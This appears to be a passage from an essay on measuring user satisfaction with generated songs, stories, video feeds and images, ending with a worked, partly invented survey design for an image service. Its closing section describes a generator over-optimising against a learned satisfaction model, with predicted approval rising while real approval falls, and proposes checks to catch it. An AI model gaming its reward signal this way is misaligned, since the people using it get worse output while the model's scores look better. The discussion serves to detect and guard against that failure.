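Either way, a rating after one play measures liking only at the start of a song's curve. The table uses invented curves for two generated songs, with liking on a seven-point scale. After n plays, liking is 3.2 + 0.32n − 0.016n² for song A and 4.0 + 0.16n − 0.016n² for song B.

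| Plays | Song A | Song B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| 15 | 4.4 | 2.8 |

A reward model trained on ratings after one play would favour song B, and a generator trained on that model would produce more songs like B. That is suitable for a ten-second jingle or background music that nobody will hear twice, but not for a song that someone wants to keep.

Surveying only people who have reached their tenth play would miss those who disliked the song and stopped listening. A service could instead pick tracks at random after the first play, replay them to the listener a few days later, and ask then. Some listeners would hear songs they'd rather not hear again, so the sample should be small. Two or three plays would show whether liking was rising or falling, though not the whole curve.

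### Who judges a story

Readers disagree about generated stories, partly according to their training. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) collected 10,920 judgements from 28 readers trained in a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) writing programme and 516 college-educated general readers, who compared excerpts by human writers with excerpts by AI models. The figures below cover only the part of the study in which the models were prompted with instructions and examples.

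An odds ratio of 1 means readers had no preference, and one below 1 means they preferred the human text. Kappa measures how much readers agree, from 0 for chance-level agreement to 1 for complete agreement.

| | MFA-trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Preference on style (odds ratio) | 0.16 | 1.06 |
| Preference on writing quality (odds ratio) | 0.13 | 1.82 |
| Agreement on style (kappa) | 0.58 | 0.10 |
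| Agreement on writing quality (kappa) | 0.41 | 0.08 |

The MFA-trained readers strongly preferred the human writing. General readers had no clear preference on style and preferred the AI writing on quality. The researchers describe the experts' preference as six- to eight-fold, which probably overstates how often they chose the human writing. General readers had an odds ratio of 1.82 and chose the AI excerpt in 50% to 62% of trials, depending on the model. If the experts' figures work the same way, their odds ratio of 0.13 means they chose the AI excerpt about a quarter of the time, a preference of roughly three to one for the human writing.

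The study's other main result was that readers preferred text from AI trained on copyrighted books over the work of expert writers. The gap between experts and AI therefore depends on how developers train the model as well as on who is judging.

*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) cites earlier studies that show a similar split. Average readers preferred AI text to the work of average writers in one study and to that of canonical authors in another, while literary experts in two other studies preferred professional writers to AI. Because these studies used different texts as well as different judges, we can't tell which difference caused the split. The comparison of MFA-trained and general readers is stronger because it recruited both groups for the same task. *The Reader is the Metric* also groups readers by the features of the texts they prefer. One group, mostly lay readers, favours accessible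 writing, varied vocabulary and rich sentences.

The low agreement among general readers matters even more for a survey than their preference for AI. If choices split roughly evenly, a kappa of 0.08 means that two readers given the same pair agree about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A reward model trained on their pooled answers can learn only the little they have in common, which may be mostly readability. Raychev and colleagues' judge agreed with Reddit votes 79% of the time, but a vote total averages out differences between readers, so the judge predicts which story will be popular better than which story one reader will like. A service that writes stories for one person at a time needs that person's own history, and a few survey answers a year won't supply much of it.

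### Satisfaction, return visits and artistic quality

Suppose an app writes a new chapter of a serial every evening. A cliffhanger brings readers back the next day, even if some of them feel cheated. A warm, complete ending leaves them satisfied but gives them a reason to stop. An ambiguous ending might impress an MFA graduate and disappoint most subscribers. The best chapter would be different depending on whether the app ranked them by return visits, satisfaction or artistic quality, and none of these measures can replace the others.

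A company can reasonably aim for reader satisfaction, return visits or quality, but it should say which one it means when it reports that a new model writes better stories. Each also needs its own measure. Readers can report whether they were satisfied, and the service's logs show whether they came back. Judging quality takes readers with some training or a standard to judge by, and there may be no agreed standard for a comic bedtime story. Combining the three into one score could let a gain in return visits hide a loss in satisfaction or quality.

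### Feeds of generated video

Two large companies have run feeds made entirely of generated video, where people watch what others have made. One is OpenAI, which launched its Sora app in autumn 2025. OpenAI listed doomscrolling and addiction among its concerns in its launch post. It promised to "periodically poll users on their wellbeing" and to offer them the option to adjust their feeds. It also said, "We are not optimizing for time spent in feed", and that the app would instead favour videos a person was likely to use as inspiration for their own.

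The polls were user-level surveys, and the post describes them as a prompt for people to change their settings, not as training data. OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) lists signals that may enter the ranking, including views, likes, comments, remixes, followed accounts and requests to "see less content like this". Survey answers are not on the list, although it gives examples and may be incomplete. Remixes are also an engagement signal and may be a better sign of value than views, but they miss people who enjoy watching and don't want to make anything. OpenAI's page states that Sora has not been available since 26 April 2026.

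Meta's Vibes feed still exists. Meta's *Introducing Vibes* (2025) presents it as a place to find creative inspiration and to make or remix short videos. Meta began testing a separate Vibes app in early 2026, according to eWeek's *Meta Tests Standalone 'Vibes' App to Compete With OpenAI’s Sora* (2026), and by August 2026 Meta's help pages mentioned Vibes apps and websites that were not yet available everywhere. Meta justified the separate app by citing "strong early traction" and growing use, in a statement quoted in Social Media Today's *Do you want to scroll through an endless feed*. Neither shows whether people were glad they had used Vibes.

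Meta has a satisfaction model for Facebook Reels and could presumably use a similar one for Vibes, but it has not published an explanation of how it ranks the Vibes feed. Meta's *Our approach to explaining ranking* links to descriptions of 30 ranking systems, including those for Instagram Stories and Facebook Dating, but none covers Vibes. The page lists its last update as December 2023, so Vibes may be missing only because the page is out of date.

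### A worked design for an image service

The following design is for an invented service, and its figures are also invented unless they come from a named study. The service has 500,000 daily users who each make four images a day, or 2 million in total. It asks about 0.5% of the images, which is 10,000 questions a day. If 2% of people answer, it gets 200 answers a day, or 6,000 a month. It surveys only the people who made the images.

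The question is "Is this image worth keeping?", with the options "yes", "no" and "not sure". It is fair to ask this about a draft, because a generator that needs fewer drafts will get more "yes" answers. The service asks half of the sampled people as soon as they have looked at the image. It asks the other half a week later, when it shows them the image again. Both groups get the same wording, so any difference between their answers comes from the delay or from who replies. The service asks no one twice, because being asked once may affect the second answer.

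The service sends the one-week question by notification or email, because people who haven't come back wouldn't see it in the app. They will still answer less often, so the model that estimates response rates needs to include whether each person has returned. The 2% response rate may be optimistic for a week-old image. At 1%, the service would have to ask twice as many people.

A fifth of users get the new version of the generator but receive half of the questions. That means 5,000 questions a day among 100,000 people, or one per person every 20 days.

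| Answers per month | Asked immediately | Asked after a week |
|---|---|---|
| New version (20% of users) | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Current version (80% of users) | 1,500 | 1,500 |

Before training anything, the service can measure how approval fades. Suppose that 70% of makers say "yes" immediately and 60% say "yes" after a week. With 1,500 answers to each question, the margin of error on that ten-point drop is about 3.4 points, so sampling error is unlikely to explain it. The service can then look for the kinds of image that lose the most approval, such as glossy portraits that impress at first sight.

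The next step is to predict the one-week answer for every other image. Six thousand answers a month are too few to train an image reward model from scratch. When Ban and colleagues trained one on about 10,000 votes, the resulting FLUX.2 model beat the original 53.7% of the time. It won 60.7% of the time with 100,000 votes and 64.2% with all their votes. The invented service would need about 17 months to collect 100,000 answers.

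It can instead do what Meta did for Reels and train a small model on top of existing ones. The inputs could be the score from a public image reward model, the share of requested elements that a checklist finds in the image, how much the image resembles the person's last 20, and how often they keep what they make. The checklist and the resemblance score don't come from votes, so they can correct errors that all the votes share.

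The service can use these predictions without changing the generator. It makes four candidates for each prompt and shows the one with the highest predicted chance of a "yes" (best-of-n sampling with n = 4). This is much like ranking a feed, and engineers can switch it off in a day. If the predictions correlate at 0.2 with people's answers, satisfaction would rise by 0.2 × 1.03, or about 0.21 standard deviations. That would raise the share of "yes" answers after a week from 60% to about 68%, but each image would take four times as much computation.

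Training the generator on the predictions could go further without that drawback, but it risks over-optimisation. The service therefore trains in rounds and collects fresh one-week answers after each. It then compares the share of "yes" answers that the satisfaction model predicted for the surveyed images with the share that people gave, using answers that the model must not have been trained on.

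| Training round | Predicted "yes" | Fresh "yes" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| 1 | 65% | 64% | 1 point |
| 2 | 70% | 67% | 3 points |
| 3 | 75% | 67% | 8 points |
| 4 | 80% | 63% | 17 points |

With 1,500 answers, the margin of error on the fresh figure is about 2.4 points, or about 3 after weighting for who replies. The gap after the second round is about the size of that margin, so the service should pause and retrain the satisfaction model on the new answers before continuing. After the third round the gap is well outside the margin, and the service should stop and go back to the second version. A company relying only on the predictions would have launched the fourth version, which people like less than the second.

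The gap gives a better warning than a comparison between versions. The difference between two versions has a margin of error of about 4 points after weighting, so the service couldn't be sure that the second round had improved on the first. Gao and colleagues' curves suggest that predicted and true quality begin to separate while true quality is still rising, so stopping at the first clear gap may give up a little improvement. That is better than training past the peak without noticing.

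Recent survey answers won't reveal every problem. Ban and colleagues identified unrequested text and the drift towards photorealism by reviewing failures one at a time, and the hypothetical service should do the same each month. It should also ask some users whether their images are becoming too alike, compare return visits between the two groups, and have a few designers rate 200 images without knowing which version made them. The service uses the one-week answers to decide whether to launch a version, but a bad result on any of the other checks can block the launch. It writes down the limits in advance.

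Each round needs a month to collect answers and another week for the last ones to arrive, so four rounds take about five months, while Meta's training runs took a day or two. The company can go faster by surveying more people on the new version, but halving the margin of error would require sending each person in the test group a question every five days.
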